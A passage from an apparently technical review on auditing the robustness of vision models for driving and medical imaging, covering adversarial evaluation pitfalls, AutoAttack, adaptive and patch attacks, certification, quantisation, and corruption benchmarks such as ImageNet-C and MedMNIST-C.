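- A one-step attack beats an iterative attack with the same budget. The iterative attack could have found the same change, so it probably got stuck.
- Accuracy does not fall towards zero as the budget grows. At a budget of 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than one constant answer.
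- An attack that uses no gradients, or one prepared on another model, does more damage than a gradient attack on the model itself.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the auditor adds steps or random restarts.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues also describe a way to test the attack itself. The evaluator replaces the model's last layer with one trained so that every test image has a slightly altered version that the model labels differently. A sound attack should find that version every time. The attack used in the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, found it for only 60% of images.

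Adversarially trained models need these checks too. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with a testing tool, cites work that traced overestimated robustness in TRADES models to gradient masking under certain training settings. The weight a developer chose for the TRADES penalty may therefore affect how far the auditor can trust a PGD score.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, now the usual standard suite, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It has fixed settings, so a developer cannot weaken it by choosing a poor step size. The current version runs four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

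- **APGD with cross-entropy loss** is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- **Targeted APGD** pushes the image towards particular wrong labels, using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the most damaging change within the budget.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients.

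An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein chose different kinds of attack because some failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well.

The scale-free loss, called the difference of logits ratio, deals with the zero gradient described above. In its untargeted form, with $z_y$ for the correct label's score and $z_{\pi_1}, z_{\pi_2}, z_{\pi_3}$ for the scores in descending order, it is

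$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Multiplying every score by ten scales the formula's numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. But the formula needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs at least four. Many medical classifiers have only two, such as benign and malignant. An auditor of such a model has to replace this part of the suite and report the replacement, which could be an attack on the unnormalized difference between the two scores.

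AutoAttack supplies the scores for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that also began in 2020. In RobustBench's early table, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0%, down slightly from 45.8% under the weaker 20-step PGD attack. Four other published defences scored between 0% and 1.4%.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 models on the leaderboard, none newer than 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 93.6% clean and 75.3% adversarial accuracy at a budget of 8. The most robust ImageNet model reached 78.8% and 62.1% at a budget of 4. All these models classify everyday photographs, so the rankings offer no direct evidence about models that detect pedestrians or read mammograms.

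Bunzel also compared the clean accuracy of 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with that of published ordinary models of the same architecture. The robust models scored 7.9 points lower on average. The ordinary models' scores came from other papers and model collections, with different training recipes, so this figure is weaker evidence than the matched comparison auditors should require.

"Tested with AutoAttack" can also refer to different procedures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, used a quarter of the test images and cut the attack from 100 steps to 40. Its scores were about half a point above the leaderboard's, a small difference but enough to reorder close competitors.

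Randomised defences are a more serious problem because AutoAttack's version for them contains only gradient attacks, so it lacks the component least affected by gradient masking. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a randomised group of models kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, far above the best entry on the leaderboard. The paper attributes this to gradient masking and says that AutoAttack's warning about randomised models is easy to miss. RobustBench excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

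*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that AutoAttack became less effective as images grew larger. A good score on a large medical scan, such as a full-size mammogram, may therefore partly reflect a weaker attack.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If the model blurs its input, the attacker optimises through the blur, and if it adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues built such an attack against a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It had seemed convincing partly because adversarial changes to its input images looked like the target object, which is common in robust models.

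They found that CrossMax, the rule for combining predictions, was hiding the gradients. They created adversarial images using a copy of the model that averaged the predictions instead, then tested those images on the original model. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
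| Prepared on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Also averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| Also with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% |

The test needed no new techniques. It used only 100 images, so each figure is uncertain by several points, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be due to chance.

AutoAttack can sometimes reveal that a model needs this treatment. In *RobustBench* (2020), the gradient-free Square Attack did much better than the gradient attacks on one defence. Restarting it 30 times instead of running it once cut the defended model's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. The software now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond what the gradient attacks did.

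No fixed procedure covers every defence, so the result depends on the evaluator's skill and effort. The audit record should list every attack tried, including those that failed, with a plot showing whether the loss had stopped rising. Ideally, someone who did not design the defence should do the evaluation.

### Other norms, budgets and types of attack

A model can withstand one set of changes and fail on another of similar size. As in the mammogram example, an $\ell_2$ budget lets the attacker concentrate the change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image to move by about 128 grey levels. Training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 grey levels never includes a change that large to any single value.

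*Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths each against 16 models. The models' worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below random guessing, even where training had improved average accuracy. The auditor should therefore report the worst result beside the average and plot accuracy over a range of attack budgets. The plot shows whether protection disappears just above the training budget, and accuracy at the largest budgets provides the test for masking described earlier.

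### Detectors and segmentation models

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, which gives one answer per image. An attacker may hide a real pedestrian, invent one on an empty road, change an object's label or shift its bounding box. Each type of failure needs its own attack and failure count, because an attack optimised to hide objects will rarely find the worst false alarm. The attack should work on the detector's raw candidate boxes, because the later step that discards weak and duplicate boxes interrupts the gradient. The auditor then scores the output of the full system.

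In segmentation, a small shift in the boundary can matter more than scattered wrong pixels. Suppose a tumour appears as a circle 20 mm across and an attack moves its outline inwards by 1 mm all round. The measured diameter falls to 18 mm, yet the Dice score is still about 0.90. The auditor should run separate attacks that shrink and enlarge the outline and report the change in measured size alongside Dice.

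Pixel budgets also describe physical attacks poorly. A patch on a road sign can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it covers only part of the scene, and the attacker cannot control the conditions in which the camera captures it. A patch seen from 20 metres covers about one sixteenth as many pixels as it does from 5 metres, and an oblique view reduces the number further. Auditors therefore need separate results for each combination of distance, angle and lighting in the operating conditions.

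### AdROD: robustness that stayed with one kind of object

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) shows how narrow adversarial training can be. The study compared several defences for camera-based detectors. Its own method, also called AdROD, generates ten slightly different detectors for each frame and combines their outputs, which makes it hard to design one patch that fools them all. AdROD trains only on unaltered images. One comparison detector was trained on images of stop signs carrying adversarial patches, and another on images of people carrying them.

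They counted an attack as successful in a frame if the detector missed the object, mislabelled it or placed its box badly. For each kind of object, the table gives the range of success rates across the patches tested, with the patches added digitally.

| Object | Undefended | Trained on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, 4 patches | 38–85% | 9–19% | 15–22% |
| Person, 2 patches | 59–69% | 65–68% | 9–17% |
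| Traffic light, 2 patches | 44–73% | 23–48% | 10–20% |
| Car, 2 patches | 87–91% | 50–61% | 25–29% |

The stop-sign detector resisted patches on stop signs slightly better than AdROD did. It gave essentially no protection against patches on people, and with a square patch it failed on about 25 more of the 426 images than the undefended detector did. It gave some protection for cars and traffic lights, but the attacks on cars still succeeded at least half the time.

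The person-trained detector did far worse than the stop-sign detector on a real stop sign with a printed patch, and it also did worse against semi-transparent patterns covering the whole sign. But Wu and colleagues do not report how it performed on people, so its training may have worked less well overall. The stop-sign detector's results are better evidence that robustness can fail to carry over from one class to another. An auditor should attack every safety-relevant class, including those the developer did not use in adversarial training.

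The printed patch's effect also depended on distance. As the car approached the sign, the patch had no effect on the undefended detector from 20 to 12 metres away. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% closer than that. The distance-weighted average is about 45%, which hides the 4-metre stretch where the patch succeeded in every frame. Failures that last many frames in a row are the most likely to affect the car's behaviour.

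AdROD reduced the average attack success rate in this test to 2.5%. In a separate trial on another organisation's vehicle, with a different camera, attacks succeeded against AdROD in 22% and 31% of frames. These percentages are imprecise, because the reported fractions are consistent with samples of only 29 and 32 frames, but they suggest that the first result may not hold for a new camera.

Wu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks on AdROD. An attacker with access to everything except the random numbers generated during use raised the success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to 25.7%, but the attack may have been too weak. When the attacker optimised the patch against ten sampled detectors at a time instead of two, success fell to 15.3%, and the patch also worked much less well on the undefended detector. Wu and colleagues conclude that AdROD makes the optimisation harder. But ten samples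 represent the defence better than two, so the drop could equally mean that the search stopped too early. Evaluators attacking Ensemble Everything Everywhere averaged over as many as 100 random draws.

The experiments cover only attacks that hide existing objects. The auditor also needs to count false detections. An early version of AdROD recovered hidden signs by keeping every box that any of the ten detectors proposed, but this lowered average precision on unaltered images from 0.562 to 0.424. The final version selects boxes more carefully and reaches 0.541.

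### What certification and formal verification can guarantee

Failed attacks never prove that no attack exists. Certified robustness supplies such a proof for a stated set of changes, usually to one image at a time. Randomised smoothing is a common method. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the chosen label has a probability of at least $p > 0.5$ under that noise, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

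$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

If $\sigma = 0.25$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and the model gives all 100 noisy copies the label that the procedure had already chosen using other copies, then with 95% confidence $p$ is at least $0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.970$, and the certified radius $R$ is about 0.47. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of this length, spread evenly, alters each value by only 0.3 grey levels. A haze that lightens every value by 20 grey levels has a length of about 30, roughly 64 times the certified radius.

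Formal verification analyses the network's arithmetic instead of sampling inputs. One approach gives each pixel a range of permitted values and calculates the resulting range of values at each later layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest possible score, no permitted change can alter the answer. However, the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. For example, if a network subtracts a pixel value from itself, the result is always zero, but a method that treats the two copies as independent will calculate that the result could differ from zero by up to twice the permitted change in the pixel. The verifier may therefore fail to prove a model safe even though no attack exists, and this problem tends to be worse in larger networks.

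Both methods can certify a wrong answer, because they show only that the answer will stay the same. An auditor should therefore ask for certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified at a stated radius. The guarantee also covers only changes to an image the sensor has already recorded. A new scanner would produce a different image of the same patient, usually well outside the certified set. A verifier can check a perception model against a mathematical model of fog, but the proof does not cover fog that behaves differently.

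Defences with guarantees can also be too slow. Wu and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker, a certifiable defence that runs the detector repeatedly with different parts of the frame masked. It took 96.6 times as long as the undefended detector, or about 1.4 seconds per frame at the speed of their embedded computer. Patches on cars still succeeded 87–91% of the time, about as often as with no defence. Wu and colleagues explain that the method works less well when the patch overlaps the object, because masking the patch also hides part of the object. These failures do not contradict ObjectSeeker's proofs, which cover only the objects and patch positions that meet the method's conditions.

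### Retesting after compression

Developers often compress a model before installing it in a car or a portable device. Quantisation, for example, replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers. Compression changes the function the model computes, so an auditor who tested the original model needs to repeat the tests on the compressed one.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) examined models that detect malaria parasites in microscope images of blood cells. Quantisation shrank the paper's main model from 110 to 28 megabytes and left its clean accuracy at about 98%. The compressed model's accuracy fell to 0% under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03, about 8 grey levels. A one-step attack had made it look safer than the original, because it kept 68% accuracy and the original only 15%.

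Hasan and colleagues attribute the 68% to gradient masking, because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. But their published procedure computes the gradients on the uncompressed model, where that rounding does not occur. If they followed it, the 68% shows only that the one-step attack transferred poorly to the compressed model. Either way, an auditor who ran only the one-step attack would have approved a model that PGD could fool on every image.

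The compressed model kept 81% accuracy when attacked with images prepared on MobileNetV3, a network with a different design. That result applies to an attacker who picks an unsuitable substitute model. An attacker with the original uncompressed weights would have a much better one.

None of these models had adversarial training, so the study cannot show how much genuine robustness survives compression. To measure this for an adversarially trained model, the auditor has to run the full set of attacks before and after compression. Some attacks should use gradients from the uncompressed copy, and others should compute gradients as if the rounding had a normal slope. Hasan and colleagues simulated the compressed model on an ordinary processor. Specialised chips can round differently, so the auditor should also run the saved attack images on the device that will be sold.

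## Testing under weather, sensor, scanner and hospital changes

Sleet or an unfamiliar scanner can change an image far more than any attack budget allows, so these changes need separate tests. An auditor can simulate the new conditions on existing images, use data already recorded in those conditions, or collect new data where the model will operate.

Simulated corruptions give the most control. Software adds fog, blur or noise to labelled test images and changes nothing else, so any rise in error comes from the alteration. The auditor can also produce conditions that are rare or too dangerous to film. But the results hold only for the simulated versions of these conditions. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Taori and others, who found that robustness to synthetic shifts did not guarantee robustness to natural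 ones.

Data recorded in real fog also capture the wet roads and headlight glare that come with it. But the data usually come from another camera or city, which makes it harder to tell what caused an error.

The auditor collects prospective data at the intended place of use, after fixing the model and the pass mark. The model can run in shadow mode, processing every case without anyone acting on its output. Only this level includes the real mix of patients and the habits of the local technicians, but it is slow. A clinic that screens 20,000 women a year, of whom 6 in 1,000 have cancer, sees 120 cancers a year and would take two and a half years to reach the 299 needed for the zero-miss test. A winter of test drives may include no freezing fog. Auditors therefore do well to start with simulation and use the model's failures there to decide which recordings to look for.

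### How a corruption suite works

Most current suites follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the ImageNet test photographs. It has 15 types of corruption at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. An earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), sets out the scoring. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

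$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

AlexNet is an early image classifier that serves as a fixed yardstick. Dividing by its error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average over all 15, which is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on unaltered images:

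$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

Suppose a model gets 20, 25, 30, 40 and 55% of foggy images wrong at the five severities, and AlexNet gets 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% wrong. The sums are 170 and 300, so the model's corruption error for fog is 57%. If the clean errors are 15% and 35%, fog adds 95 points to the model's total and 125 to AlexNet's, for a relative error of 76%. The model is far better than AlexNet in fog, but much of its lead is already present on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern on a large scale, with negligible change in relative corruption robustness between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNet classifiers.

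Severity levels have no physical unit, so an auditor can't read "fog, severity 3" as a visibility in metres. For driving, a standard fog model relates visibility to the contrast of objects at different distances. An object at distance $d$ keeps a fraction $e^{-\beta d}$ of its contrast, and visibility is the distance at which 5% remains, so $\beta$ is about 3 divided by the visibility. If the operating conditions allow visibility down to 100 metres, then at that limit a pedestrian keeps 74% of her contrast at 10 metres, 22% at 50 metres and 5% at 100. A test suite made for ordinary photographs has no distance data and applies the same fog to near and far objects, so it can obscure nearby pedestrians too much and distant ones too little.

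Autonomous driving has its own corruption test suites. In 2019, Michaelis and others brought corruption tests to object detectors with the Robust Detection Benchmark. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the forerunners of its own weather study. For lidar, *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) names KITTI-C, nuScenes-C, Waymo-C and Robo3D, the last of which also covers sensor failures. Lidar corruptions remove points, shift them, or add false returns like those from snowflakes.

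### MedMNIST-C

Medical images need their own corruptions, and these depend on the type of image. A microscope slide can have an air bubble on it, for example, but not motion blur from a patient's breathing. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applies corruptions to 12 public datasets covering 9 imaging modalities, including chest X-ray, abdominal CT, breast ultrasound and skin photographs. It sorts the corruptions into five families: digital (compression and pixelation), noise, blur, colour, and task-specific artefacts. Blood and tissue slides get stain deposits and bubbles, X-rays get four kinds of noise, and skin images get the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves. The suite sets the strength of each severity level separately for each dataset.

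The suite also changes the scoring, because class sizes in medical datasets are often very uneven. In its skin-lesion dataset, always predicting the most common class gives 67% accuracy, according to *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* (2026). Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so with seven classes, always predicting the same one scores only 14%. MedMNIST-C uses balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy, in the two ImageNet-C formulas. The table gives results for five ordinarily trained networks, averaged over the 12 datasets.

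| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted | Balanced corruption error | Relative balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 76.3 | 59.9 |

ViT-B/16, a transformer, does best by a wide margin, though its clean accuracy is about the same as AlexNet's. Di Salvo and colleagues describe VGG16's performance drop as severe because its relative error, in the last column, is 114.0, yet its accuracy fell by 14.6 points, less than AlexNet's 15.8. The two measures can disagree because relative error is an average of ratios. If AlexNet loses 1 point on one corruption and 20 on another, and a second network loses 3 and 10, the ratios are 300% and 50%. They average 175%, although the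 second network lost 13 points in all and AlexNet lost 21. An auditor should ask for the raw errors by corruption and severity, and use the summary score as a guide to them.

The 2026 distillation paper shows why auditors should also check image resizing and training augmentations when a developer reports a MedMNIST-C score. It uses three of the datasets at 28 by 28 pixels, while the suite's images are 224 by 224. Shrinking an image eightfold removes most fine noise and slight blur, so a score means little unless the auditor knows whether the images were corrupted before or after resizing. Training used only flips and rotations as augmentations for the blood-cell and skin models, but added changes in brightness, contrast and saturation for the tissue-slide model. Those added changes account for 5 of the 11 corruptions in the tissue-slide test.

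Newer suites extend the method to large general-purpose medical models. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) has 40 perturbations across eight modalities, 28 of them modality-specific. The drop in performance depended heavily on the task. It was more than 60% when fine-tuned models had to locate a region described in words, and less than 7% when untuned models wrote captions. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* combines MedMNIST-C with a second suite, MediMeta-C, and reports severe degradation in existing models that process images and text together.

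### Holding out whole families of corruption

The 2018 paper includes a rule against training on any of the 75 test corruptions, because the benchmark was meant to measure robustness to corruptions a model had not seen. This rule is too weak because it allows training on corruptions very similar to those in the test.

Suppose a model is trained on Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.14$ and tested on shot noise. Gaussian noise has the same spread $\sigma$ everywhere. Shot noise comes from counting photons, so its spread depends on brightness. On a scale of 0 to 1, a pixel of value $x$ has a spread of $\sqrt{x/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the photon count at full brightness. With $\lambda = 25$, the spread is 0.06 in a dark area ($x=0.1$), 0.14 in a mid-grey one and 0.19 in a bright one. In the mid-greys that fill much of an X-ray, the shot noise is therefore nearly the same as the Gaussian noise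 used in training.

To test how a model handles unfamiliar corruptions, an auditor should remove a whole family of corruptions, such as noise, from training before testing on any member of it, then repeat this for each of the other families. Suppose a model gets 40% of shot-noise images wrong when trained without corruptions, 18% when trained on Gaussian noise, and 36% when trained on blur, compression and colour changes but no noise. Gaussian and shot noise both make images grainy, so the 22-point drop to 18% shows that the model has learned to cope with grain. Only the 4-point drop to 36% is evidence that it copes better with unfamiliar corruptions.

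Di Salvo and colleagues used their own corruptions as training augmentation, both with and without the corruption family being tested. They measured the area under the curve, or AUC, which for two classes is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Augmentation raised AUC on corrupted images by an average of 4.0 points when the tested family was held out of training and 9.2 points when every family was included. More than half of the average benefit therefore depended on having seen the tested family. On one microscopy dataset, the gain was 0.9 points with the family held out and 9.3 points with it included.

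Even the 4.0 may be too favourable, because corruptions in different named families can have similar effects. For X-rays and CT, the suite lists brightness and contrast under colour but gamma correction under task-specific artefacts. All three mostly lighten or darken the image, so a model tested on gamma correction with the task-specific family held out has still been trained on similar changes. The motion-blur result of Mintun and colleagues, described earlier, came from a similar overlap between geometric augmentation and blur. An auditor should therefore group corruptions by their effect on the image.

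Holding out a family of changes and retraining tests the training recipe, but the product is one particular set of weights, usually trained on everything the developer had. If retraining is impossible, the auditor can use the training record to identify a family that the developer did not use and test the finished model on it.

### A lidar result without held-out families

In their lidar study, Han and colleagues held out no corruption type or severity for testing. They gave each clean training frame a corrupted copy, using one of six corruptions at severity 4 of 5: fewer points, extra points, Gaussian noise in the coordinates, background clutter, rain or snow. The corrupted test frames had the same six corruptions at the same severity. Han and colleagues used seven existing detectors to measure how much the corruption changed the detections, then trained the new detector on the frames in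 order from least to most affected. They also shrank the network to make it faster.

The table gives average precision for cars on KITTI, a driving dataset, at moderate difficulty. "Retrained" means the full-size detector trained on the mix of clean and corrupted frames, in no special order.

| Version | PointRCNN, clean | PointRCNN, corrupted | SECOND, clean | SECOND, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
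| Original | 80.65 | 61.03 | 81.61 | 62.17 |
| Retrained | 80.01 | 64.73 | 78.02 | 67.84 |
| Full method | 80.04 | 64.35 | 79.05 | 67.10 |

The original detectors had never trained on this mixture, so the retrained ones are the fairer comparison. The full method scores no higher than the retrained detectors under corruption for cars on KITTI, but its network is smaller and faster. The ordering may help on its own, since in a separate test the full-size PointRCNN scored 67.12 under corruption with it and 64.86 with random order.

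Across two datasets, two detectors and three classes, the full method beat the original under corruption in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 4.03 points on average. These results support only the claim that training on a mix of corruptions helps a detector with new scenes altered in the same way. They can't show how it would handle a type of corruption outside that mix or a different severity, and Han and colleagues say that real bad weather remains untested.

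The mixed test set also hides which corruptions the detector got better at handling. A detector could improve a lot on thinned-out point clouds, get worse in snow and still score higher overall. Other averages in the study hide similar differences. On the second dataset, ONCE, PointRCNN's gain for cars was 14.97 points within 30 metres and 0.02 beyond 50. SECOND's pedestrian detection on KITTI gained 0.81 points under corruption but lost 6.14 on clean frames, which is a bad trade-off for a car that drives mostly in dry weather.

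Rerunning the experiment with snow held out would also require removing background clutter from the training set, because clutter consists of stray points in empty space, much like the returns from snowflakes. Rain would have to be removed too.

### Recorded weather: from BDD100K to ACDC

Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving footage, and tested them on ACDC, a dataset recorded in real fog, rain and snow and at night. None of the detectors was trained with adversarial augmentation, so the results show the kind of baseline an augmented model would have to beat. They scored the detectors by average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

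| Detector | Score in clear daylight | Drop in fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% |

Every detector performed worst at night, which is believable. The fog results are less believable, because the foggy images contain only 23 buses and come from another dataset, with its own camera and streets. YOLOv8n's score for buses rose from 0.54 in clear daylight to 0.66 in fog, although fog doesn't make buses easier to see. The drop formula records any improvement like this as zero.

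Mahin and colleagues write that their design isolates the effect of the environment, but weather and dataset change together in it, and there is no clear-weather test on ACDC to pull them apart. Such a test would split the drop in two:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{BDD, clear}}-A_{\text{ACDC, fog}}}_{\text{measured}} = \underbrace{\big(A_{\text{BDD, clear}}-A_{\text{ACDC, clear}}\big)}_{\text{change of dataset}} + \underbrace{\big(A_{\text{ACDC, clear}}-A_{\text{ACDC, fog}}\big)}_{\text{fog}}.$$

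If a detector scored 0.68 on clear BDD100K images, 0.75 on clear ACDC images and 0.68 on foggy ACDC images, comparing the first and last scores would show no drop, even though fog lowered the ACDC score by 7 points. Changing datasets can also lower the score, which would make fog look more harmful than it is. Jeon and colleagues cite an experiment by Recht and others, who rebuilt the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets by repeating the original collection procedure and found that accuracy fell without any deliberate shift.

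The average scores at night depend heavily on a few buses and trucks. YOLO11m's scores fell by 22% for cars, 35% for people, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks. Each class counts for a quarter of the overall score, but the night images contain 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and 22 trucks. Buses and trucks therefore make up under 3% of the objects but account for almost three quarters of the overall drop. All three YOLO models found 5 of the 22 trucks. Even if the trucks are independent cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. Each detector was also trained only once, so small differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is better than another.

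The figures for people are more reliable and more worrying. YOLO11m found 55% of them in clear daylight and 36% at night. Describing this as a 35% drop in average precision obscures the fact that the detector missed almost half of the people even in clear daylight. Many of those it missed may have been far away or partly hidden, but the study doesn't break the misses down by distance, as an audit would have to.

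Mahin and colleagues rank the detectors by the average share of their clear-weather score that they keep in bad conditions. Faster R-CNN ranks first at 80%, compared with 75% for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m is still the better detector in bad conditions, with an average score of 0.509 against 0.450 for Faster R-CNN. DETR ranks last, but its low score in clear weather suggests that the shared training recipe suited it badly, so its rank is weak evidence about transformer detectors in general.

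The YOLO models' expected calibration error stayed below 0.03 throughout and was slightly lower at night than by day, while DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58. YOLO's good calibration at night does not mean it is safe there, because the measure covers only the boxes a detector draws and leaves out any pedestrian it misses.

### Damage to part of the image

Weather suites usually alter the whole frame, but low sun, a raindrop on the lens or a bubble on a slide affects only part of it. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, tested this on 14 models that label every pixel of a street scene. With a mask $M$ that is 1 where the damage goes and 0 elsewhere, and a corruption $c$ from the ImageNet-C set, the altered image is

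$$x_M = c(x)\cdot M + x\cdot(1-M).$$

One test divided each image into squares of 256 by 256 pixels, damaged each square with a probability of one half, and measured accuracy separately inside and outside the damaged squares. Accuracy outside shows whether the damage affects predictions elsewhere in the image, and accuracy inside shows how well a model uses the surroundings to compensate for the damage.

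Under the strongest Gaussian noise, applied to squares of the image, the average accuracy of DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone, a convolutional model, fell from 80.6% to 16.3% inside the squares and 58.1% outside them, where the image was unaltered. The accuracy of SegFormer-B1, a transformer, fell from 80.9% to 42.2% inside and 77.7% outside. Under snow, the transformers had no clear lead inside the squares but still did better outside them.

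The models' ranking reversed under attack. When Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues placed a 100-by-100-pixel adversarial patch in the centre of the image, a SegFormer model's accuracy outside the patch fell from 73% to 25% at a budget of 16. DeepLabV3 with the ResNet backbone was much more robust. The researchers attribute both rankings to global attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses the whole image to label each pixel. It lets the model use clean areas to interpret noisy ones, but it also lets a malicious patch affect labels elsewhere in the image. An auditor therefore can't infer a model's robustness to patches from its robustness to noise, or vice versa.

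The evaluators' attack figures describe a worst case for each pixel. They ran several attacks in the same patch, aimed each new one at the pixels that were still classified correctly, and counted a pixel as lost if any attack changed its classification. With five attacks in a larger patch, SegFormer models lost about 95% of their accuracy outside the patch, compared with about 60% for a single attack. No single attacked image produces the 95% loss, so the figure belongs in a table of vulnerabilities and would be misleading as a forecast of what one patch can do to one frame.

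### Several shifts at once

Several conditions can change at once. A car may drive through rain at night with a dirty lens, and a new hospital may have both a different scanner and different patients. Jeon and colleagues studied combinations of shifts by controlling which images went into the training set. In one kind of shift, a cue such as background colour was correlated with the label in training but not in the test data. In another, some values of an attribute were rare in training, and in a third they were absent. The researchers tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data.

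Accuracy generally fell as shifts accumulated, but the misleading cue was the hardest shift by itself, and adding either of the others to it made almost no further difference. When an auditor tests a model under all three shifts, the model may therefore be failing because of only one of them, and fixing the two milder problems may change nothing.

Two of the methods, ADA and ME-ADA, are forms of adversarial augmentation, and their results depended on the data. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, the plain ResNet18 averaged 81.5% on the controlled datasets, ADA 80.2% and ME-ADA 78.3%, while AutoAugment, which applies ready-made combinations of ordinary image changes, reached 85.9%. On three datasets with naturally occurring shifts, the plain network averaged 61.6%, ADA 69.7%, ME-ADA 66.4% and AutoAugment 70.3%. Without pretraining, neither adversarial method beat the plain network on those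 three. One of the three contains tumour images from several hospitals, but the others contain wildlife and satellite photographs, and the tumour result can't be separated from the average. Most of the controlled images show simple shapes, toys or faces, and some training sets had fewer than 100 images, so these results give a reason to test combinations on the road and in the clinic but can't replace those tests.

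Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Four kinds of weather, three light levels and two cameras make 24 combinations, and testing 299 pedestrians in each would require 7,176. The auditor can use recorded data for the most common and most dangerous combinations, and search the rest in simulation for those that raise the error rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if a detector misses 2% of pedestrians on a dry day, 6% in rain and 8% at night, adding the two increases predicts a 12% miss rate on a rainy night. A simulated rate of 25% would mean that rain and darkness make each other worse, and that combination would then need real recordings.

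### New hospitals and scanners

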